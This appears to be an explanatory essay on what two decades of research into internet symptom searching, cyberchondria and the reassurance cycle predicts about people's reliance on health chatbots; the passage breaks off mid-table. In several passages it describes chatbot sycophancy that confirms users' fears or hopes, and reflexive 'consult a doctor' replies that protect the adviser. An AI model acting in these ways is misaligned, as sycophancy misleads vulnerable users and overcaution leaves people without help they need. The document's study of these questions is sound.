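# What research on internet health searches predicts about how people defer to AI advisers

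## What does it mean to defer to an adviser, and why study search engines to predict it?

Online health information seeking is the use of the internet to learn about symptoms, illnesses and treatments. For most of its history, it meant typing a few words into a search engine and reading some of the results. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have spent more than twenty years studying whether it frightens people, whether it helps them judge their symptoms, whether they believe results that are wrong, and what happens when they take their findings to a doctor. About a third of US adults now ask health questions of chatbots, conversational AI systems built on large language models (programs trained on text to produce replies). Research on chatbots is much newer, so the older research is an obvious place to look for predictions about how far people will accept what an AI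 system tells them about their health, and what will happen if they do.

### Deference, trust and reliance

Deferring to an adviser means accepting the adviser's judgement because the adviser gave it, without checking the reasons for it. A patient who takes a doctor's word that a mole is harmless is deferring, but one who reaches the same conclusion by learning the warning signs of melanoma and checking the mole against them is not.

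Philosophers disagree about how complete deference should be. According to preemptionism, a layperson who recognises a reliable authority should replace their own reasons with the authority's verdict, rather than weigh the verdict alongside them. The argument is that if a doctor is right more often than a patient, the patient's adjustments to the doctor's verdict will tend to make it worse. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, accepts that some AI systems may count as authorities but thinks preemption is riskier with them than with people. An authority can overlook something the layperson knows, and users impressed by a system's record may assume that it has taken everything into account. AI systems also often give no warning when a question is beyond their competence, whereas a human expert may hesitate or contradict themselves.

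Lange argues that people should treat an AI system's output as one reason to weigh alongside their own. They should hold back from deferring when the question lies outside the area where the system has proved reliable, when the system shows bias or recurring errors, when a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or when they have relevant information that plausibly did not go into the output. Otherwise they should defer, so the two views lead to the same advice on many everyday questions. Someone at home with a headache would find these conditions hard to apply. Patients know things about themselves that they haven't typed in, but few know how well a chatbot performs on headaches.

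Deference also differs from trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. Someone with no doctor and no money may act on a chatbot's advice while doubting it, and someone who trusts a chatbot may still sometimes ignore it.

Appropriate reliance is following an adviser when it is right and not when it is wrong. Overreliance is following wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting correct advice. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces these two errors to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley, who wrote of the "misuse" and "disuse" of automation.

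### Why one number is not enough

Suppose a chatbot gives a user 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. The user follows 60 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones.

| | Adviser right (80) | Adviser wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| User follows (75) | 60: appropriate reliance | 15: overreliance |
| User rejects (25) | 20: underreliance | 5: appropriate reliance |

The user accepted 15 wrong answers and rejected 20 right ones, even though following 75% of the advice sounds like sensible, slightly guarded trust. The user followed three quarters of the right answers and three quarters of the wrong ones, so the choice of what to follow did not depend on whether the advice was correct, and choosing at random could have done as well.

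If every question has just two possible answers, such as "see a doctor today" or "wait", then rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. This user ends up right 65 times out of 100, and would have been right 80 times by following every answer. Another user with the same 75% rate would be right 95 times by rejecting all 20 wrong answers and only 5 right ones, or 55 times by accepting every wrong answer and rejecting 25 right ones. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows formally that accuracy can vary this way at the same rate. In its example, people who follow an AI system at a single fixed rate may be right every time or only a third of the time, depending on which recommendations they follow.

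Even the count of 75 may overstate the chatbot's influence. If the user already held the same opinion, nobody can tell whether the advice made any difference, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out. Experimenters therefore often ask people for their own answers before showing them the advice, then see who changes their mind. Suppose the user already agreed with 40 of the chatbot's answers and kept to all 40. The user then gave way in 35 of the 60 disagreements, or 58%.

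Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, define reliance as a rate of this kind, the probability that a person chooses the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own. They also object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance. Suppose an AI gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, to a user whose own guesses are poor and who can't tell which answers are wrong. The rational policy is to follow all 100, but by the usual definition the user has then overrelied 20 times. Guo and colleagues would instead compare the user's rate of following with that of a rational decision-maker who had the same information, and would count the failure to tell good advice from bad as a separate loss. Their objection seems right if the aim is to assign blame. But wrong health advice can hurt people who follow it even if they couldn't have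 known better, so it is still worth counting each case.

### Triage, and what an honest adviser does

Many important decisions in health advice concern triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care and whether they should get it at home, at a surgery or in an emergency department. Some studies call this choice the disposition. It differs from diagnosis, and *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* gives the example of a person with severe chest pain and breathlessness, who should seek emergency care even if nobody yet knows the cause. Undertriage means advising less urgent care than the case needs, and overtriage means advising more. A user who follows the advice may stay at home with a heart attack in the first case, or lose an evening and pay a large bill in the second. Simply counting errors gives both the same weight, which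 is partly why Guo and colleagues prefer to measure errors by their consequences.

So far "deference" has described what the user does, but advisers can also defer, by handing a question to someone better placed to answer it. Honest deference means that an adviser says what it knows, how sure it is and when someone else is better placed to judge, and doesn't refer people merely to protect itself. An adviser that adds "consult a doctor" to every reply, even one about a paper cut, protects itself but doesn't help a reader who needs to know whether tonight's pain can wait until Monday. Never referring anyone would be no more honest. At least one developer, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has publicly set itself a similar aim, describing a frank friend with a doctor's knowledge who treats users as intelligent adults.

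### How many people ask chatbots about their health

People now use chatbots for health information alongside older sources, not in place of them. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults for the March edition of its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026). In the previous year, 80% had sought health information or advice from a health professional, 68% from a search engine and 32% from a chatbot. The 32% probably understates exposure to AI health advice, since search engines now often put AI summaries at the top of their results.

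Use of AI for health is growing quickly. In its June survey of 2,480 adults, KFF found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. Other surveys asked somewhat different questions but got similar totals. In Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a survey of 3,488 adults in late June 2026, 34% said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. West Health (2026), working with the pollster Gallup, found that one in four adults used AI for health in the last quarter of 2025.

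KFF and Pew Research Center report very similar findings on what people ask about, although KFF asked about physical health in the past year and Pew asked about any use at all.

| Use of chatbots, % of all US adults | KFF, March 2026 | Pew Research Center, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 27 (includes general information on conditions) | 25 (finding the cause) |
| Test or lab results | 19 (includes diagnoses) | 20 |
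| Treatments | 19 | 22 |
| Whether to see a doctor | 16 | 15 |

About one adult in six, then, has used a chatbot for something very close to triage.

Speed is the most common motive for using AI for health. Among people who had done so, 65% told KFF that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. Another 41% wanted to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider, and 36% felt more comfortable asking in private. Cost was a major reason for 19%, and having no regular provider or no appointment was one for 18% (38% among users under 30). These last two groups matter for any theory of reliance because they may follow a chatbot for lack of an alternative. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as a provider's, though 65% called this at least a minor reason.

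These polls can't show whether anyone relied on advice appropriately, because they record use and opinion but not whether the advice was correct. The closest measure is in KFF's June poll, where 56% of adults were confident that they could tell true from false health information from a chatbot. The share was 69% among people who used AI for health at least monthly, but the poll didn't test whether they were better at it.

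### Why search is a reasonable precedent

People ask AI chatbots much the same health questions they asked search engines. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and found 15,555 conversations about health. General health information was the largest category in every country, and questions about symptoms and existing conditions made up roughly another third. They also cite an analysis of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot, in which about one in five concerned the user's own symptoms or conditions, often outside clinic hours. As with search, the person asking is a layperson, often with no clinician there to catch a mistake.

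Many people use a chatbot like a search engine. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) examines 11,000 health conversations from public collections of chatbot logs. Users asked for information almost four times as often as they did anything else, and 55% of conversations ended after a single exchange. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analyses patient logs from 956 visits, in which 81.5% of conversations ended after a single exchange.

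Some findings from search studies may depend on people seeing a results page with a list of ten links, and these may not apply to chatbots. Findings that come from human habit, such as wanting to hear that one is well, should still apply.

### Where a chatbot differs

The most visible change is that a chatbot composes one answer, while a search engine returns a ranked list. Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Truth*, describe this as passing the work of judging sources from the user to the platform. They put mental health questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview and recorded 15,942 citations. Ten websites supplied 43.6% of the citations in English, and 7.3% of all responses cited nothing. Users can still open the links, but they have less to prompt them to compare sources. The finding that people adopt wrong answers from search results might therefore hold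 more strongly for chatbots, because no page that disagrees appears next to the wrong answer. The finding that searching increases worry might hold less strongly if the worry comes from skimming a list in which brain tumours appear next to tension headaches, but not if the chatbot's single answer dwells on the tumour.

A chatbot also takes in personal details. In KFF's March poll, 41% of people who had used AI for health had uploaded medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. An answer fitted to a person's age and history could help them judge their symptoms more than search did. But an answer could also seem fitted when it isn't, whereas readers of a general web page may at least suspect that it wasn't written for them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had an AI model grade ChatGPT's replies twice, once alone and once alongside what the user had revealed in earlier conversations.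 About one in four conversations that passed when the replies were graded alone failed when the grader saw the user's history. The grader was not a clinician, and the grades measure risk rather than injury, but fasting advice that suits a healthy adult doesn't suit someone with an eating disorder.

Chatbots also allow follow-up turns, which appeared in 45% of the conversations studied by Paruchuri and colleagues. The chatbot can use these turns to ask for facts that the user didn't think to mention. Sayres and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, built a chatbot that did this, and participants in a randomised, blinded study rated it more helpful and relevant than a baseline system. These ratings don't show whether participants made better decisions. If good questions correct a mistaken first guess, they could weaken anchoring, the habit of keeping one's first judgement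 after seeing new information. For an anxious user, follow-up turns might also strengthen reassurance seeking, which means repeatedly asking for confirmation that one is well, with relief that soon fades. Repeated searches turn up different pages and eventually a frightening one, whereas a chatbot is available to reassure at any hour, for as long as the user keeps asking.

The social manner of chatbots could affect deference in ways that search research had little occasion to test. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which people saw chatbots as more human-like and less biased than search engines, and trusted them more. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links deference to the similar impression that a system which displays its reasoning has a superior mind behind it. If people defer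 to chatbots because of such impressions, findings about how readers judge websites may predict less than findings about how patients treat doctors. Patients may feel that a chatbot's view is already a second opinion, whereas a printout from a website gave them something to ask the doctor about. This could increase whatever friction search caused between patients and doctors, but the conversation with the chatbot could equally reduce it by helping patients to put their question clearly.

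Lastly, chatbots tend to agree with what the user already believes or wants to hear, which is known as sycophancy. Anthropic acknowledges it as a problem in some AI models and reports work to reduce it in its own. Search engines have a similar fault, since a person who types "is my headache a tumour" will get pages about tumours. But the results may also include a headline that contradicts the searcher, which a sycophantic reply would leave out. Paruchuri and colleagues found that real health conversations contain leading questions that can prompt such agreement. Sycophancy would most likely strengthen the influence of prior beliefs. A frightened user would hear that the fear is reasonable, and a user who hopes to avoid the hospital would hear that waiting is fine. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) also notes from earlier research that people who agree with an AI system's conclusion can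 become less critical of its reasoning. If that happens, sycophancy would do the most harm to users who began with a wrong idea, and they would have the least reason to notice.

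## Does looking up symptoms make people more anxious, and do chatbots change that?

Cyberchondria is unfounded health worry that grows through online searching. Journalists coined the word from "cyber" and "hypochondria", and two Microsoft researchers, White and Horvitz (2009), set out to measure the worry in *Cyberchondria*. They counted which illnesses appear on web pages about common symptoms, tracked what people typed during real searches, and surveyed 515 people about their experience, which was the only point at which they asked people how they felt.

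### Headaches and brain tumours

White and Horvitz began with a random sample of 40 million web pages. For each of three symptoms, they picked two common, harmless causes and one serious cause, and counted how often each cause appeared with the symptom. They left out cases where a negation appeared near the symptom, as in "headache not malignant". Then they searched for each symptom alone on Microsoft's general search engine and on MSN Health and Fitness, a specialist health site, and made the same count in the top ten results.

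| Symptom | Cause | Sample of the web | Specialist health search | General search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headache | Brain tumour | .03 | .00 | .26 |
| | Tension | .68 | .75 | .48 |
| | Caffeine withdrawal | .29 | .25 | .26 |
| Muscle twitches | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | .07 | .00 | .50 |
| | Muscle strain | .40 | .66 | .38 |
| | Benign fasciculation (harmless twitching) | .53 | .34 | .12 |
| Chest pain | Heart attack | .15 | .10 | .37 |
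| | Heartburn | .57 | .52 | .28 |
| | Indigestion | .28 | .38 | .35 |

Serious illnesses made up a far larger share of the mentions in the general search engine's results than in the other two sources. For muscle twitches, half of the mentions in those results were of ALS, which about one American in 55,000 develops each year.

The three figures for each symptom add up to 1 in every column, so .26 is brain tumour's share of the mentions of three chosen causes of headache, which don't include migraine. It is not the chance that a headache means a brain tumour. Authors also have good reason to write more about tumours than about coffee, however likely each is to be the cause.

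A real probability has to start from how many people get brain tumours. White and Horvitz give the US incidence as 0.000116 a year, or 11.6 people in every 100,000. Suppose that all 11.6 have headaches, which makes headaches look as dangerous as possible, and that half of the 100,000 have at least one headache during the year. Then:

chance of a tumour, given a headache = 11.6 ÷ 50,000 ≈ 0.00023

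That is about 1 in 4,300. The assumption that half of people had a headache during the year is only for illustration, but changing it doesn't make the search figure plausible. If just one person in ten had a headache, the chance would still be only about 1 in 860. For 26% to be right, no more than 45 people in 100,000 could have had a headache that year. Even the web sample's 3% would require fewer than 400 in 100,000.

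The .00 from the specialist search means that none of ten pages paired a headache with a brain tumour. It isn't a probability either, since a few people with headaches do have a brain tumour.

A single base rate (how common an illness is before considering symptoms) may not be enough to judge what chest pain means. White and Horvitz cite yearly rates of first major heart and circulatory events of 0.003 for men aged 35 to 44 and 0.074 for men aged 85 to 94, about 25 times higher. Two men of these ages who typed "chest pain" would have got the same results, though the older one had much more reason to be alarmed. A doctor would have considered their ages and asked about the kind of pain.

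In the survey, 24% of people said they always or often took the order of search results as a sign of how likely each illness was, and only 22% said they never did. White and Horvitz attributed this to two biases. Base-rate neglect is the failure to account for how rare an illness is. Availability bias is judging something to be more likely because examples come easily to mind, as tumours may after reading about them. They also suspected a feedback loop in the search engine. If worried people click on frightening results, and the ranking system treats clicks as a sign of relevance, those results will move up the page and frighten more people. The remedies they proposed included showing incidence rates above the results.

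### What people typed next

The page counts show what searchers might see. To find out what searchers did, White and Horvitz used eleven months of records from people who had agreed to let a Microsoft browser toolbar log the pages they visited. About 250,000 users, a quarter of the sample, made at least one medical search. White and Horvitz concentrated on the 8,732 who had searched for one of twelve common symptoms, such as headache, rash or fatigue, and on the 11,158 sessions with those searches. A session ended after 30 minutes without activity.

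A session counted as an escalation if the user searched for a symptom and then for a serious illness linked to it, or added a word like "severe", as in "severe chest pain". Going from "headache" to "brain tumor treatment" was an escalation, while going from "headache" to "caffeine withdrawal symptoms" was a non-escalation. All other sessions counted as no change.

By this count, 5.3% of sessions escalated, 7.4% moved to a harmless explanation and 87.3% did neither. But the automatic method missed many escalations because it covered only certain pairs of symptom and illness, which didn't include rash and meningitis, for example. White and Horvitz therefore labelled 250 of the no-change sessions by hand and found signs of escalation in 31% of them, which would bring the total to about a third of all sessions. That seems too high, because some users named the illness before the symptom or in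 the same query and may have been worried before they started. Excluding their sessions leaves roughly one in five.

None of this shows that anyone felt anxious, as White and Horvitz acknowledge. They could not be certain that users were becoming more worried, so they widened their definition of cyberchondria to include increased attention to and interest in serious illness. Someone who types "brain tumor" after "headache" may be frightened, but could also be curious or following up on something a doctor said.

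### Who escalated, and for how long

In sessions that escalated, users viewed an average of 29 pages and typed 25 queries, compared with 16 pages and 17 queries in sessions that moved to a harmless explanation. They also got a larger share of their medical pages (25% against 19%) from addresses ending in .edu, .gov or .org, which White and Horvitz treated as trusted sources. White and Horvitz suggest that reading more pages, from more sites and in more detail, may make escalation more likely. But these totals include what users read after escalating, so worry could equally have caused the reading. Better evidence for their view comes from before the change, when users opened about two pages between the symptom and the serious illness, and about one between the symptom and the harmless explanation. Users seldom returned to harmless explanations after a session had escalated.

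Some people may also be disposed to escalate. Of the 700 users who went one way or the other, only 21 did both at different times. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the average user had only 2.3 sessions about symptoms and so had little chance to do both. White and Horvitz also found that five features of people's medical searching, such as the number of medical queries per day, explained about a tenth of the variation in how often they escalated.

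Some concerns lasted for weeks. In the logs, 1,177 users (13.5%) came back in a later session to a symptom, illness or explanation they had already searched for. Repeat searches for serious illnesses came 19 days apart on average, and about two thirds of these were for cancer. Another pattern, seen in 480 users (5.5%), was to start a session on something else and then return to the health concern. White and Horvitz treat this as a possible sign of lasting anxiety, and for a few people it probably was, since medical searches interrupted more than 15% of their sessions. But a person who had just received a cancer diagnosis would have searched in the same way.

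White and Horvitz's survey helps here, although it has its own weaknesses. They invited 5,000 Microsoft employees, and the 515 who took part were mostly men, with an average age of 36. About nine in ten had at some time gone from looking up a symptom to reading about a serious illness, and 21% did so always or often. Few were habitual worriers, and their average health anxiety was 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10. *Experiences with Web Search on Medical Concerns and Self Diagnosis*, White and Horvitz's fuller report of the same survey, says that searching had at some time made 38.5% of them more anxious about a condition they thought they had, and 50.3% less anxious.

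Not all of the worry was unfounded. In the survey, 24% believed that something they read online had led them to make a medical appointment they would otherwise have skipped. The appointment showed that the worry was unjustified for 73% of these people, but not for the other quarter or so.

A later laboratory experiment by Singh and Brown did record what people felt. According to Schenkel, Jungmann and colleagues (2021), in *Conceptualizations of Cyberchondria and Relations to the Anxiety Spectrum*, about 60% of participants escalated at least once, and people were more anxious after escalated searches than after other searches, whatever their health anxiety beforehand. People with high health anxiety were also more likely to escalate. The link between escalation and anxiety supports the assumption behind the log study, but it doesn't prove that escalating caused the anxiety, because a participant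 who grew frightened halfway through would also be more likely to type "cancer".

### The reassurance cycle

Clinical psychologists say people search for symptoms repeatedly because it sometimes brings relief. If searching only frightened people, most would presumably stop. The same explanation applies to any source of reassurance, including doctors, relatives and medical books.

1. A person notices a bodily sensation, such as a twitching eyelid, and takes it as a sign of serious illness.
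2. They become anxious and pay closer attention to their body, so they notice more sensations.
3. They look for reassurance, for instance by searching for the symptom.
4. If they find it, the anxiety falls. The relief rewards the search and makes another one likelier the next time they are afraid.
5. Doubt returns. They may wonder whether they described the symptom properly, or notice a new one, and they check again.

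Psychologists call step 4 negative reinforcement, meaning that a behaviour grows stronger because it takes away something unpleasant. They call the search a safety behaviour, something people do to ward off a feared danger. Because the person credits the checking with keeping them safe, they never learn that the twitch would have gone away by itself. According to earlier research summarised in *Can I Trust My Body?* (Pan, Hui and Prpa, 2026), reassurance can reinforce the belief that the threat needed checking, and repeated checking erodes people's confidence that the threat has passed.

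Sometimes the person finds something frightening at step 3. Brown and colleagues treat this as a separate path in their 2019 model, which Schenkel and colleagues describe. On this path, the person keeps searching for a page that will relieve the fear, and may begin to worry about the searching itself, feeling unable to stop.

Researchers disagree about what to call cyberchondria. Starcevic and Berle define it as searching that only amplifies distress, whereas others classify it as ordinary reassurance seeking, which calms people at first but keeps them anxious in the long run. *Cyberchondria and complexity* (Martino, Giacobello and colleagues, 2026) describes both, with each search tending to intensify anxiety but also bringing brief relief before new doubts. Schenkel and colleagues suggest that intermittent reinforcement connects the two, because searching sometimes soothes people and sometimes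 alarms them, and habits that are rewarded only occasionally are hard to break. The bursts in the search logs fit this explanation, since 78% of queries about a symptom came within two weeks of a user's first query about it, but a ten-day cold would also produce bursts.

A treatment study offers some support for the cycle. Newby and McElroy tested an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which helps people test and change anxious thoughts and habits. They added exercises for cutting down on health searches. Cyberchondria fell much more in people who took the course than in a comparison group that received another active treatment, and this fall statistically accounted for part of the fall in health anxiety. But the course also taught other skills, and Schenkel and colleagues point out that cyberchondria may have fallen because people became less anxious about their health.

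### Measuring cyberchondria

Cyberchondria has no agreed definition, and none of the current classifications of mental disorders recognises it, as Vasiliu and Ciobanu (2025), in *Diagnosis and therapeutic challenges in the exploration of cyberchondria*, note. Researchers therefore measure it by questionnaire. Most use the Cyberchondria Severity Scale, which McElroy and Shevlin published in 2014. It has 33 items, each on a five-point scale, in five groups:

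- **Compulsion:** health searches interrupt other activities.
- **Distress:** searching brings worry, panic or irritation.
- **Excessiveness:** the person searches repeatedly for the same thing and consults many sources.
- **Reassurance:** the person feels a need to ask a professional about what they found.
- **Mistrust:** the person trusts their own research over a doctor's opinion.

The three mistrust items fit poorly with the rest of the scale, and many studies now leave them out. *Cyberchondria, Health Anxiety, and Sleep Quality* reports that shorter versions with 15 and 12 items are also in use, and that the 12-item version is used in Arabic and other languages.

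People who score high on this scale also tend to have high health anxiety. Schenkel and colleagues combined 12 samples with 4,653 participants, mostly in the United States, and found a correlation of .63, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An earlier meta-analysis by McMullan and colleagues found .62 across ten studies. A correlation of .63 means the two scores share about 40% of their variation (.63 squared).

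The raw correlations were somewhat lower, between .51 and .67. Schenkel and colleagues corrected them for measurement error because imperfect questionnaires make real relationships look weaker. They divided each raw correlation by the square root of the product of the two scales' reliabilities. In one of the American samples, the raw correlation was .59 and the reliabilities were .91 for health anxiety and .96 for cyberchondria, so the corrected correlation was .59 ÷ √(.91 × .96) = .63.

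The association is strong and appears almost everywhere. Jungmann and Dessauer's *Health-Related Internet Use and Cyberchondria in Adolescents* (2025), a survey of 159 German teenagers, found a correlation of .54. But the correlation is weak evidence about cause. Searching may make people anxious, or they may search more because they are already anxious. People who find uncertainty hard to bear may be prone to both, and in the survey intolerance of uncertainty correlated with cyberchondria about as strongly, at .55. An undiagnosed illness would also give someone a reason both to worry and to search.

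The questionnaires also overlap. Health anxiety scales measure whether people worry about being ill, and the distress items in the cyberchondria scale measure whether they worry when they look up illness. Someone who worries about their health all day will score high on both, even if searching adds nothing to the worry. In the meta-analysis, health anxiety correlated most strongly with the distress items (.66), as we would expect from the overlap, and most weakly with the items on mistrust of doctors (.24).

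More surveys that measure everything at one time won't settle whether looking up symptoms makes people more anxious. *Impact of Cyberchondria on Health and Quality of Life*, a scoping review, found a significant link between cyberchondria and anxiety in 61% of the studies it covered. In *Rumination as a Mediator Between Intolerance of Uncertainty and Online Health Anxiety*, Apostol, Trifu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people who dislike uncertainty brood more, and whether the brooding leads to cyberchondria. Their results were consistent with both ideas, but they had only 96 participants when their own sample-size calculation called for 166, and they measured everything at one time, so nobody can tell which came first.

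Studies that follow people over time are more useful. Martino and colleagues cite research of this kind in which searching and health anxiety each increased the other. Jungmann and Dessauer cite one longitudinal study and one experiment in which searching triggered or intensified worry. Most likely, each causes the other, although the .63 figure doesn't measure how strong either effect is.

### Why some people feel worse and others better

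Looking up symptoms online makes some people more anxious and others less. *Position* (2025), a paper on overcautious health answers from chatbots, describes a 2016 study in which people with high health anxiety felt more anxious after checking their symptoms online, while people with low health anxiety felt more relief. The Microsoft survey found a similar pattern. Of the 18 respondents who called themselves hypochondriacs, about two thirds said that searching had at some time made them more anxious, and about a third said it had made them less anxious. Among the other respondents, 37.5% said it had made them more anxious and 51% said it had made them less anxious.

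Ordinary searchers also have mixed reactions. Of the 132 teenagers in Jungmann and Dessauer's survey who looked up health topics, 52% reported worries afterwards, 37% anxiety, 30% relief and 47% "hardly a feeling". They could tick several answers.

These opposite reactions can cancel out in an average. Suppose 100 people look up a symptom. Twenty have high health anxiety, and their scores rise by 4 points. The other 80 feel reassured, and their scores fall by 1 point. The average change is zero, although a fifth of the group feels much worse. A similar effect may explain why average anxiety didn't change in Levine and Mehrotra's experiment, discussed in the next section, where participants searched on behalf of fictional patients. People may also worry less about an invented illness than about their own chest pain.

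For most people, looking up a symptom probably causes little anxiety and often relieves it. The risk seems to fall mainly on a minority who were already anxious and who also search the most. In the Microsoft survey, self-described hypochondriacs made about five times as many health searches as everyone else. Anxious people therefore account for a larger share of health searches than their numbers would suggest.

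### What changes with a chatbot

There is very little direct evidence on whether chatbots make people more or less anxious about their health. In October 2026, Aadam, Daahiye and colleagues wrote in *Generative AI, cyberchondria, and digital health inequality* that nobody had yet established that generative AI (AI that composes text, as chatbots do) causes cyberchondria. Their literature search wasn't exhaustive, but there seems to be no published trial that assigned people with health anxiety to a chatbot or a search engine and then tracked their worry.

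Some trials have tested chatbots built as treatments, and Pan and colleagues list several. In one, 41 people with panic disorder used either a scripted chatbot that delivered CBT or a book about the condition for four weeks. Panic severity fell significantly in the chatbot group but not in the book group, which is encouraging but doesn't establish a significant difference between the groups. Results from a program that leads patients through a fixed course of therapy are also a poor guide to the effects of ChatGPT, which will discuss a lump in someone's neck as often as they bring it up.

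Clinicians have begun to report problems with general-purpose chatbots. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may repeatedly check things or ask for reassurance to quiet a doubt. Elias Aboujaoude, who runs an OCD clinic at Stanford, told Crisis Now it had become more evident over the previous six to ten months that chatbots may reinforce patients' existing anxious tendencies and, in some cases, bring on new symptoms. In a 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, Ashley Golden and Aboujaoude describe a model of how general-purpose chatbots can keep OCD and anxiety disorders going.

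*Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* reports similar behaviour among people seeking psychotherapy at a university hospital in Germany. Some repeatedly asked chatbots whether bodily symptoms could mean a severe illness, and one, while anxious, asked what enlarged lymph nodes feel like and whether it could be cancer. Only nine patients mentioned bodily concerns of this kind, while others used chatbots to calm themselves during panic. These reports show that the reassurance cycle also occurs with chatbots, but not that chatbots make it worse, because clinics see people who are struggling and are unlikely to see anyone whom a chatbot has calmed for good.

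The most detailed evidence comes from one person, Pan, who has panic disorder and is the first author of *Can I Trust My Body?*. Panic disorder causes sudden attacks of fear, with a racing heart or breathlessness that can feel like a heart attack. Pan and colleagues used chat records, diaries and health data to reconstruct 43 episodes of panic-like symptoms over three years. Pan used ChatGPT in 31 of them.

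Some of ChatGPT's explanations helped Pan long afterward. When numb hands made Pan fear a stroke, ChatGPT explained that rapid breathing can lower carbon dioxide in the blood and cause tingling on both sides of the body. Pan was calmer when the sensation returned, and does not recall being troubled by it after autumn 2025. In the same conversation, ChatGPT also mentioned breathing into a paper bag, which is unsafe according to current guidance. Pan had previously relied on search engines, and with ChatGPT felt less caught in the cycle of looking up illnesses, comparing them with bodily sensations and growing more afraid.

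Other answers gave Pan new things to fear. During one attack, Pan took a prescribed sedative and the panic had begun to ease, but ChatGPT listed the drug's serious reactions and warning signs, leaving Pan with new bodily signs to watch for.

The records also show the reassurance cycle. In one episode Pan reported a raised blood pressure, and ChatGPT replied that the number alone wasn't an emergency. Pan measured again and reported back, then did so again when the reading finally reached 125/79. Pan turned out to have taken more than 30 readings in half an hour. By then ChatGPT had identified the checking as the problem, and it told Pan to stop measuring. The conversation ends there, so it isn't known whether Pan did. On another occasion ChatGPT said Pan could stop monitoring a new medication after two or three days of readings within a certain range, with no warning symptoms. Pan then asked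 whether the blood pressure was stable now. ChatGPT said it was, and offered another set of criteria.

However, ChatGPT did more than reassure Pan. Of the 792 replies that Pan sorted by main purpose, 97 tried to interrupt repeated checking, 114 offered reassurance, and 207 explained a symptom. ChatGPT could respond only to what Pan typed, whereas friends and relatives changed the subject or suggested taking off the watch that Pan kept checking for heart-rate readings.

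This is one patient's experience, and nobody can separate ChatGPT's effect from other influences. Full panic attacks became much rarer over the three years, but Pan was also seeing a counsellor every month, taking medication for most of that time and learning from each episode. Pan alone coded the replies, and OpenAI changed the underlying models during the study. Pan is also unusually skilled at using health data and knew a good deal about panic before ChatGPT existed. The study is most useful for showing what can happen during and after a conversation, which neither search logs nor questionnaires record.

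The search research and the thin evidence on chatbots suggest that chatbots could either reduce anxiety or increase it. A chatbot can do the headache calculation above in a few seconds, and can ask about age and other symptoms before it mentions a tumour. That should reduce the escalation that occurs when people treat search results as a guide to how likely each illness is, though not in every case. *Position* describes a user worried about the complications of a procedure who asked Google's AI Overview and Perplexity, and both gave answers that could needlessly feed health anxiety. Overcautious answers may also frighten people, as a later section discusses.

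The other effect is on people who can't stop asking. A chatbot that explains things kindly and correctly will probably relieve them more often than a search engine would. If the account of the reassurance cycle is right, such reliable relief could make each conversation calmer while strengthening the habit of asking. Pan's counsellor similarly worried that sycophancy would make unhelpful ways of thinking harder to change.

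An experiment that measured anxiety just before and after a single conversation could therefore make a chatbot look harmless, or even helpful, for people it was drawing into repeated checking. To detect the repeated checking, researchers would have to follow people with high health anxiety for weeks and record how often they consult the chatbot and how they feel after each answer.

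## Did search engines help people judge their symptoms?

Researchers need to know what was wrong with a person to tell whether searching helped them judge their symptoms, and they usually don't. *Web Use for Symptom Appraisal of Physical Health Conditions*, a systematic review, found that most studies didn't follow up on whether the people searching received a diagnosis. Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented patients, whose illnesses they choose. Levine and Mehrotra (2021) used invented patients to compare people's judgement before and after a search in *Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians*.

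### Five thousand people and 48 invented patients

In April 2019 Levine and Mehrotra recruited 5,000 US adults through a survey company, matching the national population by age, sex and region. Each person read one of 48 case vignettes and imagined that it was happening to a close family member. Each vignette described a patient in under 50 words of simple language and had an agreed correct answer. The cases ranged from viral infections to heart attacks, with 12 at each of four levels of urgency: emergency care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week, and care at home.

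Participants named the three diagnoses they thought most likely, chose a level of care, and rated their anxiety and confidence. They then searched the internet in any way they liked, for 12 minutes on average, and answered the same questions again. Levine and Mehrotra counted a diagnosis as correct if any of the three was right. In their main analysis of triage, they checked only whether people chose correctly between care that day (an emergency department or a same-day appointment) and less urgent care.

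After searching, correct diagnoses rose from 49.8% to 54.0%. Correct triage decisions went from 74.5% to 74.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Average anxiety stayed at 3.3 on a five-point scale, and confidence at 3.8. Twenty-one primary care physicians who judged the vignettes without the internet got 95.7% of diagnoses and 91.2% of triage decisions right. Searching closed about a tenth of the gap in diagnosis between laypeople and doctors, and none of the gap in triage.

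### Who changed their minds

The average change was small because some people's judgments improved while others' got worse. Levine and Mehrotra report how many people changed, and the other numbers are calculated from their percentages.

| Answers before and after searching | Diagnosis | Triage |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | about 2,220 | about 3,400 |
| Wrong, then right | 478 | 311 |
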